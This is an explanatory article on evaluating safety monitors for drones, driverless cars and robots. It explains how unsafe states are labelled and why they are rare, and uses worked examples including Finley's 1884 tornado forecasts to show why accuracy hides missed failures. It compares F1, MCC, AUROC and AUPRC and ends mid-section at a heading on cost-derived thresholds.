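# Predicting rare unsafe states in drones, vehicles and robots: why high accuracy hides missed failures

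## What a safety monitor predicts and why unsafe examples are scarce

A safety monitor is a program that watches an autonomous machine, such as a drone, driverless car or robot, while it runs and warns when it is in or near an unsafe state. Some monitors apply handwritten rules, such as a minimum altitude. Others learn from recordings of past operation in which every stretch of data is labeled safe or unsafe. The scarcity of unsafe recordings is chiefly a problem for monitors that learn from data.

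*Uncertainty-Guided Label Rebalancing for CPS Safety Monitoring* (Ayotunde, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned monitor for a small drone. CPS stands for cyber-physical system, a machine that software controls through sensors and motors. The drone's sensors continuously report three position coordinates and a heading, the direction in which its nose points. The monitor divides this stream into windows of 25 time points, about two and a half seconds of flight, so each window holds 100 numbers. A classifier, here a neural network that processes the sequence both forwards and backwards, estimates the probability that each window is unsafe as a score between 0 and 1.

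The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a decision threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a window that scores 0.62 sets off the alarm and one that scores 0.48 does not. Raising the threshold reduces both correct and false alarms. After an alarm, the drone may brake or hover, or a person may take over. Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025), whose simulated flights supply the drone data, note in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* that the law requires commercial drone flights to have a human pilot watching and ready to take control.

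### How a window gets its label

Someone has to choose a rule for labeling windows as unsafe, because the stream doesn't include those labels. The rule partly determines how many unsafe examples the data will contain.

The easiest rule to automate is a distance limit. Ayotunde and colleagues label a window unsafe if the drone comes within 1.5 metres of any obstacle at any of the window's 25 time points. A simulator records every obstacle's position, so a computer can apply this rule to thousands of flights, but the rule is crude because it considers only distance. Khatiri and colleagues knew the 1.5-metre figure from earlier work but decided against a fixed limit for their own labels. Instead, three of them looked at plots of each flight and voted. They counted a flight as unsafe if the drone came within 1 metre of an obstacle, or if it passed at 1 to 3 metres on a path that suggested a high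 risk of collision. The 1.5-metre limit can therefore label a squeeze between two obstacles at 2 metres safe when reviewers would call it unsafe, and label a calm pass at 1.2 metres unsafe when they would call it safe.

Some dangers can't easily be measured as a distance, so annotators mark the interval in the recording when they occur. Ayotunde and colleagues also use recordings of a four-legged robot that a person steered through a forest, where vegetation could trap its legs. Annotators marked the intervals when the robot was commanded to move but was stuck. Any 5-second window that overlaps one of these intervals counts as unsafe, even if the overlap lasts a fraction of a second.

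A third rule labels each complete run as failed or succeeded, based only on how the task ended. *SAFE* (2025) uses this rule to train a failure detector for robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Nobody has to find the moment when a run went wrong, which saves a great deal of work. But Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) object in *FailureSpot* that every step of a failed run then counts as failure, including the opening steps in which the robot behaved normally. If the gripper misses its object at window 80 of a 100-window run, the task rule labels all 100 windows unsafe, while a rule that starts at the mistake labels only 21. The task rule therefore makes unsafe data look plentiful, but 79 of its labels are wrong.

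Finding the moment of failure is slow, because a person must go through the video frame by frame, and it sometimes requires judgement. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) instead uses Google's Gemini model to estimate the time from video of a failed run and then refine it on a slowed clip. The failure time is the earliest point at which the mistake that caused the failure becomes apparent. If there is no single mistake, it is the point at which a human operator would step in. If the robot behaves sensibly but too slowly, it is the end of the run.

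### Detecting a present danger and predicting a coming one

The drone rule labels each window using the same two and a half seconds of data that the classifier reads. A monitor trained on these labels learns to detect unsafe states rather than predict them, because by the time a window counts as unsafe, the drone is already too close or was a moment ago. Prediction requires labels based on what happens after the window. *Understanding Online Failure Prediction in Linux Through Complementary Multi-View Explainability* (2026) sets out a general form for computer systems, in which a prediction at time *t* covers an interval that begins at *t* + *L* and lasts for a period *P*. *L* is the lead time, the warning that a correct alarm gives, and *P* is the prediction window. *Predicting machine failures from multivariate time series* (2024) applies the idea to industrial machines, with almost no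 gap between the data and the prediction window. It labels a stretch of sensor data "failure" if the stretch that follows contains at least one alert code.

Work on cars has set these two periods in different ways. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018), the label covers the present moment and the next 2 seconds, so a correct warning may leave the driver no time to react. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) puts a "reaction period" between the window the monitor should flag, which is about 3 seconds long, and the moment the car crashes or leaves the road. This gap allows time for countermeasures, but the authors expect prediction to get harder as the gap gets longer. Frames just after a crash get no label, so that a car still returning to the road is not counted as driving normally.

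Other monitors have no fixed horizon. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes one that predicts at each step whether the run will end in failure, however far off the end may be. Ma and colleagues call a monitor "reactive" if it must first see the consequences of an action on camera, and "proactive" if it scores the action before the robot carries it out. Two monitors that both "predict failure" may therefore have different tasks. The task also affects how scarce unsafe examples are, because with a longer prediction window, more of the data before each event counts as unsafe.

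### Why unsafe windows are few

Unsafe examples are scarce because engineers design these machines to avoid unsafe states. A drone with an obstacle-avoidance module spends nearly all its time clear of obstacles, and each improvement to the module leaves a monitor with fewer unsafe examples to learn from. Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that as driverless cars become safer, safety-critical events become rarer and therefore harder to learn. They write that the ratio of common to rare examples in safety-critical perception tasks often exceeds a million to one, whereas the usual methods for rebalancing data work for ratios below about a thousand to one.

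Liu and Feng also analyze the effect on learning mathematically. A neural network learns by estimating, from a batch of examples, which small change to its parameters would improve it (the gradient). Suppose that only the critical examples, a share *ρ* of the total, contribute to that estimate on average, and that the size of an example's contribution is statistically independent of whether the example is critical. Then the variance of the estimate from all examples is at least 1/*ρ* times what it would be if the training program set the contribution of every non-critical example to zero. With one critical example in 1,000, the variance is at least a thousand times greater. The first assumption is strong for a safety monitor, because a classifier also has to learn from safe windows what safe operation looks like. Liu and Feng say they make it mainly to simplify the analysis, and that the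 variance still rises steeply when ordinary examples contribute a little.

Römer and colleagues point out that deliberately causing robot failures would endanger the robot and its surroundings, and that there are too many ways to fail to cover them all. They therefore train their monitor only on successful runs and have it flag departures from them. This removes the need for unsafe training examples, but unsafe test examples are still needed to measure how many failures the monitor misses. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* used a simulator for its evaluation because existing public driving datasets contained no crashes or cars leaving the road. Khatiri and colleagues used a program to search for unsafe cases by shifting, turning and resizing obstacles over many simulated flights until the drone got into difficulty.

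Even a dangerous journey consists mostly of safe windows. Liu and Feng (2022) observe in the preprint *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that a trajectory that ends in a crash may not be safety-critical until another road user makes a hostile manoeuvre. For example, a ten-minute drone flight contains 240 windows of two and a half seconds. If the drone spends four seconds too close to a wall, two or three of those windows are unsafe. If 25% of flights include such a pass and the rest are safe, only about 0.3% of all windows are unsafe.

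### Rarity in training, in testing and in operation

Prevalence is the share of examples that are unsafe. Researchers often report class imbalance instead, as a ratio of safe to unsafe examples. A ratio of *r*:1 means a prevalence of 1/(*r* + 1). Prevalence can vary within a project. Ayotunde and colleagues split their drone windows by time, using the earliest for training and the latest for testing. The ratio was about 76:1 in the training data and 13:1 in the test data, or prevalences of 1.3% and 7.1%. For the forest robot, 23.8% of training windows were unsafe, compared with 13.4% of test windows.

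Laboratory test sets often contain a much higher proportion of failures than any working machine would produce. The three robot controllers that Ma and colleagues monitor fail in between 19% and 46% of their simulated runs. The extra failures make the monitor's miss rate easier to measure. If only one window in 1,000 were unsafe, as might happen in normal operation, a test on 5,000 windows would include about five unsafe ones, and a single extra miss would raise the measured miss rate by 20 percentage points. However, a test set with so many failures does not resemble the conditions in which the monitor will work.

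Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes and 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million miles. If the cars averaged 20 miles an hour and a monitor read 3-second windows, about one window in 90 million would contain an injury crash. Liu and Feng argue that training data for rare events should also include near misses, which are more frequent. A sensible labelling rule would therefore give a higher prevalence, though probably still far below that of the laboratory sets.

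### The four outcomes

Each window is labeled safe or unsafe, and the monitor either raises an alarm or does not, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe window** | Caught (true positive, TP) | Missed (false negative, FN) |
| **Safe window** | False alarm (false positive, FP) | Correct silence (true negative, TN) |

The basic measures are fractions of these counts:

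- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all windows that the monitor labels correctly.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of unsafe windows that it flags. One minus recall is the miss rate.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are correct.
- False-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of safe windows that it wrongly flags.

Precision and the false-alarm rate are easy to confuse because both involve false alarms. Precision is the fraction of alarms that are correct, while the false-alarm rate is the fraction of safe windows that trigger an alarm. The number of safe windows is usually enormous, so the false-alarm rate can be low even when most alarms are false. Suppose 100 of 100,000 windows are unsafe, and a monitor catches 90 of them but also raises 500 false alarms. Its recall is 90% and its false-alarm rate is only 0.5%, but its precision is 90/590,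 or about 15%, which means more than five in six alarms are false. At 1,200 windows an hour, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% produces about six false alarms an hour.

A monitor that never warns misses all 100 unsafe windows but correctly classifies the other 99,900, so its accuracy is 99,900/100,000, or 99.9%. The useful monitor's accuracy is lower, at 99.5%. The monitor that never warns has a recall of zero and a false-alarm rate of zero, and its precision is undefined because it raises no alarms.

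### What each kind of evidence can observe

Some effects of rarity can be derived mathematically, but how a particular learning method copes with it has to be tested. Controlled experiments remove some examples of one class from a dataset and keep everything else the same. This isolates the effect of imbalance, though the artificial rarity may not resemble the real thing. In a simulator, experimenters can produce as many crashes as they need and record every distance, but they also decide, in effect, how common danger will be. Tests on physical robots include real sensor noise and real contact with the world, usually with far fewer runs and with labels that depend on human judgement. Audits re-examine monitors published by others and check how their scores were calculated, including whether the count was by window or by event, since one near-collision can fill several windows.

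Only records from machines in service show how rare unsafe states are in actual use, and these records are incomplete. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), explains that companies in the United States must report crashes of their self-driving vehicles but not the miles they drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Crash reports are also a poor guide to a monitor's false alarms, because companies do not have to report an alarm when no crash follows.

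## How accuracy hides missed failures, and what other metrics show

Accuracy counts every window equally, so when nearly all windows are safe, the score depends almost entirely on how the monitor treats the safe ones. Call the number of windows *N*, the prevalence *π*, the recall *R* and the false-alarm rate *F*. There are *πN* unsafe windows, and the monitor flags *πRN* of them. There are (1 − *π*)*N* safe windows, and the monitor correctly stays silent on (1 − *π*)(1 − *F*)*N*. Adding these two numbers and dividing by *N* gives

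accuracy = *πR* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *F*).

Recall appears only in the first term, which can never exceed *π*. In the drone test data of Ayotunde and colleagues, 7.1% of windows are unsafe, so a monitor that catches every unsafe window has an accuracy only 7.1 percentage points higher than one that catches none, if their false-alarm rates are equal. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the gap is 0.1 percentage points, and a rise of about the same size in the false-alarm rate cancels it. As *π* approaches zero, the recall term vanishes and accuracy approaches 1 − *F*.

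In the earlier example, where 100 of 100,000 windows are unsafe, a monitor might run at any of three thresholds. At the highest, it never warns, and its accuracy is 99.90%. At the middle threshold, its recall is 50% and its false-alarm rate is 0.1%, so it catches 50 unsafe windows, raises about 100 false alarms and has an accuracy of 99.85%. At the lowest, its recall is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 1%, so it catches 90 unsafe windows, raises 999 false alarms and has an accuracy of 98.99%. Accuracy falls each time recall rises, so an engineer who set the threshold by accuracy would choose the one at which the monitor never warns.

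A monitor that never warns has an accuracy of 1 − *π*. Subtracting this from the formula leaves (TP − FP)/*N*, so a monitor is more accurate than one that never warns only if it raises more correct alarms than false ones, which means a precision above 50%. With a prevalence of 0.1% and a recall of 90%, its false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.09%, or roughly one false alarm an hour at 1,200 windows an hour. Many useful monitors would not meet this requirement. If an alarm only makes a drone hover for a few seconds, for example, its operator may accept ten false alarms for every collision avoided.

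### Finley's tornadoes

Weather forecasters ran into this problem in 1884. Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps had spent that spring forecasting, usually twice a day, whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results:

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| **Tornado forecast** | 28 | 72 |
| **No tornado forecast** | 23 | 2,680 |

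Finley was right in 2,708 of 2,803 forecasts, or 96.6%. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert replied that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. Only 28 of Finley's 100 tornado forecasts came true, short of the 50% he needed to match the accuracy of always forecasting "no tornado".

Finley's tornado forecasts were still informative. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, puts their recall at 54.9% and their false-alarm rate at 2.6%, whereas random forecasts issued equally often would have caught only about two of the 51 tornadoes. Stephenson also calculates what would have happened if Finley had tossed a coin before each tornado forecast and issued it only on heads. He would have had about 14 hits, 37 false alarms and 37 misses. Recall would have halved to 27%, but accuracy would have risen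 from 96.6% to 97.4%. Randomly discarding alarms can raise the accuracy of any monitor with a precision below 50%.

The replies to Finley contain early forms of several metrics that engineers now use for safety monitors. Gilbert proposed dividing the hits by all occasions on which a tornado was forecast or occurred, which gives 28/123, or 0.228. This score always ranks forecasters in the same order as F1. He then proposed a version that subtracts the hits expected by chance. The philosopher C. S. Peirce suggested recall minus false-alarm rate, which gives Finley 0.523 and a forecaster who never predicts a tornado zero. Balanced accuracy is the same measure on a different scale. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle's formula, which gives Finley 0.142, is the square of what is now called the Matthews correlation.

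### Scores at a single threshold

The table applies the modern versions to the three thresholds of the 100,000-window example.

| | Never warns | Middle threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe windows caught | 0 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| False alarms | 0 | 100 | 999 |
| Accuracy | 99.90% | 99.85% | 98.99% |
| Precision | undefined | 33% | 8.3% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| F2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
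| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 75% | 94.5% |
| Matthews correlation | undefined, usually set to 0 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

All the summary scores except accuracy put silence last. They disagree about the other two thresholds.

**F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). The formula leaves out true negatives, so the huge number of safe windows can't inflate the score. But monitors that miss very different shares of the unsafe windows can have the same F1. The middle threshold has an F1 of 0.40, with a recall of 50% and a precision of 33%. A monitor that caught only 25 of the 100 unsafe windows and raised no false alarms would also have an F1 of 0.40, even though it missed three quarters of the unsafe windows instead of half.

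**F-beta** can weight precision and recall differently. The formula is (1 + *β*²) × precision × recall / (*β*² × precision + recall), and a *β* above 1 gives more weight to recall. F2, the usual choice when misses matter more, still favours the middle threshold here. The low threshold scores best only when *β* exceeds about 3.2. Choosing *β* therefore means judging how many false alarms one caught failure is worth. Cost-based scores make that judgement easier to examine because they require someone to state it explicitly.

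*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) checks 32 measures against two requirements. First, a measure's expected score should be best when the model outputs the correct probabilities. Second, the measure should either describe purely statistical performance or properly weigh the consequences of errors. F1 is the only one of the 32 that fails both.

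**Balanced accuracy** is (*R* + 1 − *F*) / 2. The unsafe class counts for half of the score however rare it is, and a detector that never raises an alarm always scores 50%. However, balanced accuracy can remain high even when false alarms are frequent. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page from an Australian weather-research group, notes that Peirce's score tends towards recall when events are rare, because most cases are non-events correctly given no alarm. Balanced accuracy has the same tendency. Suppose a fourth threshold gave a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Balanced accuracy would rise to 95%, slightly above the low threshold's score, while false alarms would rise from 12 an hour to 60. For this reason, *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which concerns software that looks for early cancer in the oesophagus, warns that balanced accuracy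 can overstate how useful a detector will be in a clinic.

**The Matthews correlation coefficient**, or MCC, is the ordinary correlation between alarms and unsafe labels, each coded as 0 or 1:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts, and Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, argue that it should be the standard metric for two-class problems. For rare events, however, it behaves much like F1. When almost every window is safe and the monitor rarely raises an alarm, the factors that involve true negatives nearly cancel, leaving approximately the square root of precision times recall. This is the geometric mean of precision and recall, whereas F1 is their harmonic mean. For the two thresholds, the approximation gives 0.41 and 0.27, which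 match the exact values to two decimals. As with F1, many different mixtures of misses and false alarms can produce the same MCC.

Readers should also check which scale a study uses. The coefficient usually runs from −1 to 1, but Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, report it on a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale a monitor no better than chance gets about 0.5, which someone expecting the usual range might mistake for a respectable correlation.

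### Precision in the laboratory and in operation

Precision depends on how common danger is, and the relationship follows from the same counts as the accuracy formula. A monitor raises *πRN* correct alarms and (1 − *π*)*FN* false ones, where *FN* here means *F* times *N*. Dividing the correct alarms by all alarms gives

precision = *πR* / [*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*].

The odds form is easier to work out mentally. The ratio of correct to false alarms is (*R*/*F*) × *π*/(1 − *π*). If a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, an alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 90. Prior odds of one to nine then give ten correct alarms for each false one, while prior odds of one to 999 give about one correct alarm for every eleven false ones.

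The next table changes only the prevalence and keeps this monitor's recall and false-alarm rate fixed. The 30% prevalence is within the range of failure rates in Ma and colleagues' robot tests, which count whole runs. The 7.1% comes from the drone test data, and the 1.3% comes from the drone training data.

| Prevalence | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy of never warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
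| 30% | 97% | 0.94 | 96.3% | 70.0% |
| 7.1% | 87% | 0.89 | 98.4% | 92.9% |
| 1.3% | 54% | 0.68 | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 0.15 | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.02 | 99.0% | 99.99% |

In the laboratory, about one in 39 of this monitor's alarms is false. In an operation where one window in 10,000 is unsafe, the same monitor has higher accuracy, but 111 of every 112 alarms are false. Readers therefore learn little about how often the alarm will be wrong in service from a paper that reports only precision or F1 on a test set with many failures. They can work out the precision for their own conditions if the paper also gives recall, the false-alarm rate and the prevalence.

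When an event is very rare, a monitor must have a very low false-alarm rate for even half its alarms to be correct. The estimate given earlier for Waymo's cars was one injury crash in about 90 million windows. At that rate, a monitor with a recall of 90% could raise no more than about one false alarm per 100 million safe windows. With 3-second windows, that is one false alarm in nine and a half years of continuous driving.

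The calculation assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate will be the same in operation as in the test, which may not be true. A test made up of dramatic failures can overstate recall, and one whose safe windows all come from calm flights can understate the false-alarm rate. The table shows how much prevalence alone worsens the results.

### Areas under curves

The scores so far describe a monitor at one threshold. Researchers who don't want to commit to a threshold often report the area under a curve instead. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against false-alarm rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe window gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 at any prevalence. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015),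 in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, point out that its random baseline equals the prevalence and so changes with the data.

In the worked example, joining the points for the middle and low thresholds to the ends of the ROC curve with straight lines gives a rough AUROC of 0.947. The corresponding AUPRC is about 0.22, compared with 0.001 for random scores. If half the windows were unsafe, the same monitor would have the same AUROC but an AUPRC of about 0.96.

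Measured points can be joined with straight lines on a ROC curve, but not on a precision-recall curve. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) shows that filling in a precision-recall curve requires interpolating the counts of correct and false alarms and recomputing precision at each step. In the paper's example, with 433 positive cases among more than 56,000, a detector whose only measured point has 2% recall and perfect precision has a true area under the curve of 0.031. Using a straight line gives an area of 0.50 instead.

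AUROC gives little weight to the thresholds at which a monitor for rare events might run. At 1,200 windows an hour, a false-alarm rate of 1% means 12 false alarms an hour. In the example, the part of the curve with false-alarm rates of 1% or less contributes 0.007 of the 0.947 AUROC. The rest comes from thresholds with higher false-alarm rates, including some at which the alarm would sound almost constantly.

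Both areas depend only on the order of the scores, so neither shows whether the monitor, as installed, ever warns. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with a cancer model. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave both areas unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against the more extensive surgery. If a safety monitor's probabilities were divided by 100, none would cross a threshold of 0.5, so the monitor could have an AUROC of 1 and a recall of zero.

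Luck can also produce a high AUROC. Hermary and colleagues evaluated random predictions 100 times at each of many class ratios. In the most imbalanced tests, a lucky run could reach an AUROC of about 0.75, while F1 and the MCC rarely differed much from their averages. The likely cause is the small number of anomalies, rather than the ratio. If a test contains a single anomaly, random scores are equally likely to rank it anywhere, so the AUROC differs from 0.5 by 0.25 on average. With 100 unsafe windows among 100,000, the standard deviation of the AUROC for random scores is only about 0.03.

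AUPRC can also mislead, because a long failure can inflate it. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that detect when a learned controller has met unfamiliar conditions, compares detectors on whole runs and on a version that matches safe and unsafe moments in time. On whole runs, every moment after the disturbance begins counts as positive, so the random baseline is high and AUPRC rises with it. The benchmark therefore uses the matched AUROC as its main score and AUPRC as a secondary one. Even after matching, the two metrics can rank detectors differently. One detector has an AUROC of 0.495, slightly worse than chance, and an AUPRC of 0.556, while another has a higher AUROC of 0.539 but a lower AUPRC of 0.530.

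### The dispute over AUPRC

Many machine-learning papers say that AUPRC is the better choice when one class is rare. The argument goes back to Davis and Goadrich, who wrote that ROC curves can look too optimistic on skewed data. When there are very many safe examples, a large increase in false alarms barely changes the false-alarm rate, but it lowers precision, which compares false alarms with correct ones. Saito and Rehmsmeier gave the example of a classifier with 60% recall and a 40% false-alarm rate. Its precision is 60% on ten positives and ten negatives but 33% on five positives and fifteen negatives, although its accuracy is 60% in both cases. They concluded that the precision-recall plot gives a more accurate idea of how a classifier will perform in future.

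Davis and Goadrich also built two rankings of 20 positive and 2,000 negative examples in which the ranking with the higher AUROC has the lower AUPRC. The first ranking has an AUPRC of 0.514, compared with 0.038 for the second, because it places more than half of the positives near the top. However, its AUROC is lower, at 0.813 compared with 0.875. They also proved that if one monitor's ROC curve lies on or above another's everywhere, the same is true of their precision-recall curves. The areas can therefore conflict only when the curves cross, which means that one monitor is better at some thresholds and worse at others. The choice between the monitors then depends on which thresholds matter.

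McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, make this the centre of their case against the usual advice. Their first theorem writes both areas in the same terms. Pick an unsafe window at random and set the threshold *t* at its score. Let *F*(*t*) be the false-alarm rate at that threshold, *A*(*t*) the share of all windows that score above it, and E the average over unsafe windows. Then

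AUROC = 1 − E[*F*(*t*)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − *π*) × E[*F*(*t*) / *A*(*t*)].

The only differences are the fixed factor 1 − *π* and the division by *A*(*t*). At high thresholds, few windows score above *t*, so the division gives each false alarm more weight. The prevalence of unsafe states does not determine which weighting is right.

The second theorem applies this to single errors. Suppose a safe window ranks immediately above an unsafe one, and an improved model swaps them. AUROC rises by the same amount wherever the pair ranks, but according to the theorem, AUPRC rises more the higher the pair's scores. In the 100,000-window example, every such swap adds about 0.0000001 to AUROC. Swapping the top two windows adds 0.005 to AUPRC, while swapping those in places 1,000 and 1,001, with 89 unsafe windows above them, adds 0.0000009, over 5,000 times less.

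The theorem is slightly too strong as a general rule. AUPRC is commonly computed as the average of the precision at each unsafe window. In a ranking that has, from the top, four safe windows, four unsafe, one safe and one unsafe, correcting the lower of the two adjacent misordered pairs adds 0.011 to this average, while correcting the upper pair adds 0.010. Correcting a lower pair can therefore add more when a cluster of unsafe windows sits just above it. The tendency McDermott and colleagues describe is still strong when unsafe windows are scarce and scattered.

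Their third theorem applies to data with two groups. If unsafe cases are rare enough in one group, and the model's probabilities for that group are accurate, the single correction that most improves AUPRC will almost certainly be in the other group. For drones, the groups might be flights through forest and flights over open fields, where unsafe cases are rarer. An engineer who kept choosing the model with the highest AUPRC could end up with a monitor that improves in forest but stays poor over open fields.

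The experiments support this, though not strongly. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly corrected whichever error most improved either AUPRC or AUROC. Using AUPRC favoured the 5% group, while using AUROC improved both about equally. In a more realistic version, they shuffled the scores slightly, kept the best of 15 shuffles and repeated this 25 times. Choosing by AUPRC lowered the AUROC of the 1% group. Each group had only 100 or 200 examples, so the rarer group would have had only one or two positives. On four real datasets about people, divided by sex and by race, results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences. The bias towards the higher-prevalence group grew as the prevalences diverged, with a rank correlation of 0.905, but the authors call the effect mild.

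They also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that state the usual advice. Of these, 167 cite no source for it, and 135 cite only papers that don't say it. The source cited most often is Davis and Goadrich, who recommended looking at the precision-recall curve but didn't say that the area under it is the better summary.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by simulation in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (2024). They fixed the score distributions of three classifiers and varied the ratio of positives to negatives from 1:1 to 1:99, running 1,000 simulations at each ratio. AUROC stayed constant, but AUPRC changed drastically. At the same point on one classifier's ROC curve, precision was 0.87 at a ratio of 1:9 and 0.39 at 1:99. Subtracting the random baseline from AUPRC, or dividing by it, did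 not make the values comparable across ratios, because the effect of the ratio depends on the classifier.

McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when misses are the more serious error, because the operator will then choose a low threshold and improvements among low scores matter most. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are much worse than misses and fairness between groups is not a concern. A drone or car monitor fits neither description well, because misses can be disastrous but a pilot who hears 12 false alarms an hour may start ignoring the alarms. The thresholds of interest lie in a narrow band of low false-alarm rates. AUROC gives this band almost no weight, and AUPRC may give too much weight to the first few alarms. The critics are right that rarity alone is no reason to use AUPRC, but that doesn't make AUROC informative about a monitor that must keep false alarms rare.

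No one seems to have directly rebutted McDermott and colleagues. The closest to a reply is *Resolving Power*, a simulation study of how well AUROC and AUPRC separate classifiers of similar quality, given the noise in a finite test set. AUROC usually separates them better, but AUPRC is better among classifiers that are already good. Practice in 2026 remains divided. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), on a heart-rhythm disorder, selects models by average precision because a screening tool works from the top of the ranked list, but also reports AUROC. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both AUROC and AUPRC, and instead uses the highest recall achievable while keeping the share of alarms that are false below a limit.

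That criterion is closer to a monitor designer's problem because it starts from what the operator can tolerate. *PSA*, an AI safety forum post, recommends a simpler version, which is to report recall at a fixed, low false-alarm rate. It follows research on privacy attacks, which uses rates of 0.1% and 0.001%. In the worked example, recall is 50% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so the monitor misses half of the unsafe windows and raises about one false alarm an hour. Choosing the rate still requires judging how bad a missed failure is compared with a false alarm.

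### How many unsafe events a test needs

All these scores are estimates from a finite test, and the certainty of the recall estimate depends on how many unsafe events the test contains. Adding a million safe windows would make the false-alarm rate more certain but would not improve the estimate of recall.

If a monitor catches *k* of *n* independent unsafe events, *k* follows a binomial distribution. A standard 95% interval for the true recall, the Wilson interval, is

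[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

with *p* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96. For 9 catches out of 10 it runs from 60% to 98%. For 90 out of 100 it runs from 83% to 94%, and for 900 out of 1,000 from 88% to 92%. Finley's forecasts show the contrast between the two rates. If his 2,803 forecasts count as independent, the interval for his false-alarm rate is narrow, 2.1% to 3.3%. The interval for his recall, which rests on 51 tornadoes, is 41% to 68%.

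A perfect result on a small test is especially easy to overrate. A monitor that catches all five unsafe events in a test has an observed recall of 100%. Stephenson mentions a simple correction for small samples, adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss, which lowers the estimate to 6/7, or 86%. At 95% confidence, the true recall could be as low as 55%, since a monitor that catches 55% of events has a 5% chance of catching five in a row.

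The same reasoning shows how many events a test needs to support a claim of high recall. If the true recall were 99%, the probability of catching *n* independent events without a miss would be 0.99^*n*. To claim a recall of at least 99% with 95% confidence, that probability must be no more than 0.05, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1. The test therefore needs 299 events with no misses, or 473 if the monitor misses one. With no misses, claiming a recall of at least 90% takes only 29 events, and claiming at least 99.9% takes 2,995.

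Windows from the same near-collision are not independent, because a monitor that recognizes one will often recognize the others. Suppose the 100 unsafe windows in the example came from 25 close passes of four windows each, and the monitor always caught or missed the whole pass. There would be only 25 independent results, so the interval around a recall of 90% would widen from 83–94% to about 72–97%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, with four windows per event and 1,200 windows an hour, collecting 299 events would take about 1,000 hours of operation.

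The wait becomes impractical for rarer events. At the injury-crash rate Waymo reports, its driverless cars would have to travel about 446 million miles to record 299 crashes, over one and a half times the distance they had covered by June 2026. Engineers therefore have to stage or simulate unsafe events to measure recall with any confidence. They can still measure the false-alarm rate in ordinary operation, where safe windows are plentiful, and use it with recall in the precision formula to estimate precision. The less the staged or simulated events resemble real failures, the less reliable this estimate is.

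## Costs, thresholds and weighted losses

A monitor can miss almost every unsafe window even when its training worked as intended. Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that is lowest when each window's score equals its true probability of being unsafe. If 3% of the windows that look alike to the monitor are unsafe, the best score for all of them is 0.03. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor raises no alarm for any of these windows, which is correct for 97% of them but misses the 3% that are unsafe.

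Probabl's *Imbalanced classification*, a tutorial from a machine-learning software company, demonstrates this on simulated data. It generates a million examples from a known formula with five inputs, makes 2.5% of them positive, and fits a model of the same form. The model recovers the formula, and its probabilities match the observed frequencies. Its accuracy is 98%, but its recall rounds to zero because the five inputs rarely contain enough information to raise an example's predicted probability above 50%. A model can give a rare event a high probability when the data identify it clearly, but whether a drone hits a wall two seconds from now may depend on a gust that no sensor has yet recorded.

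In *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, Ling and Sheng (2008) argue that class imbalance matters only if one type of error is worse than the other, or if the model is used on data that differ from its training data.

### A threshold derived from costs

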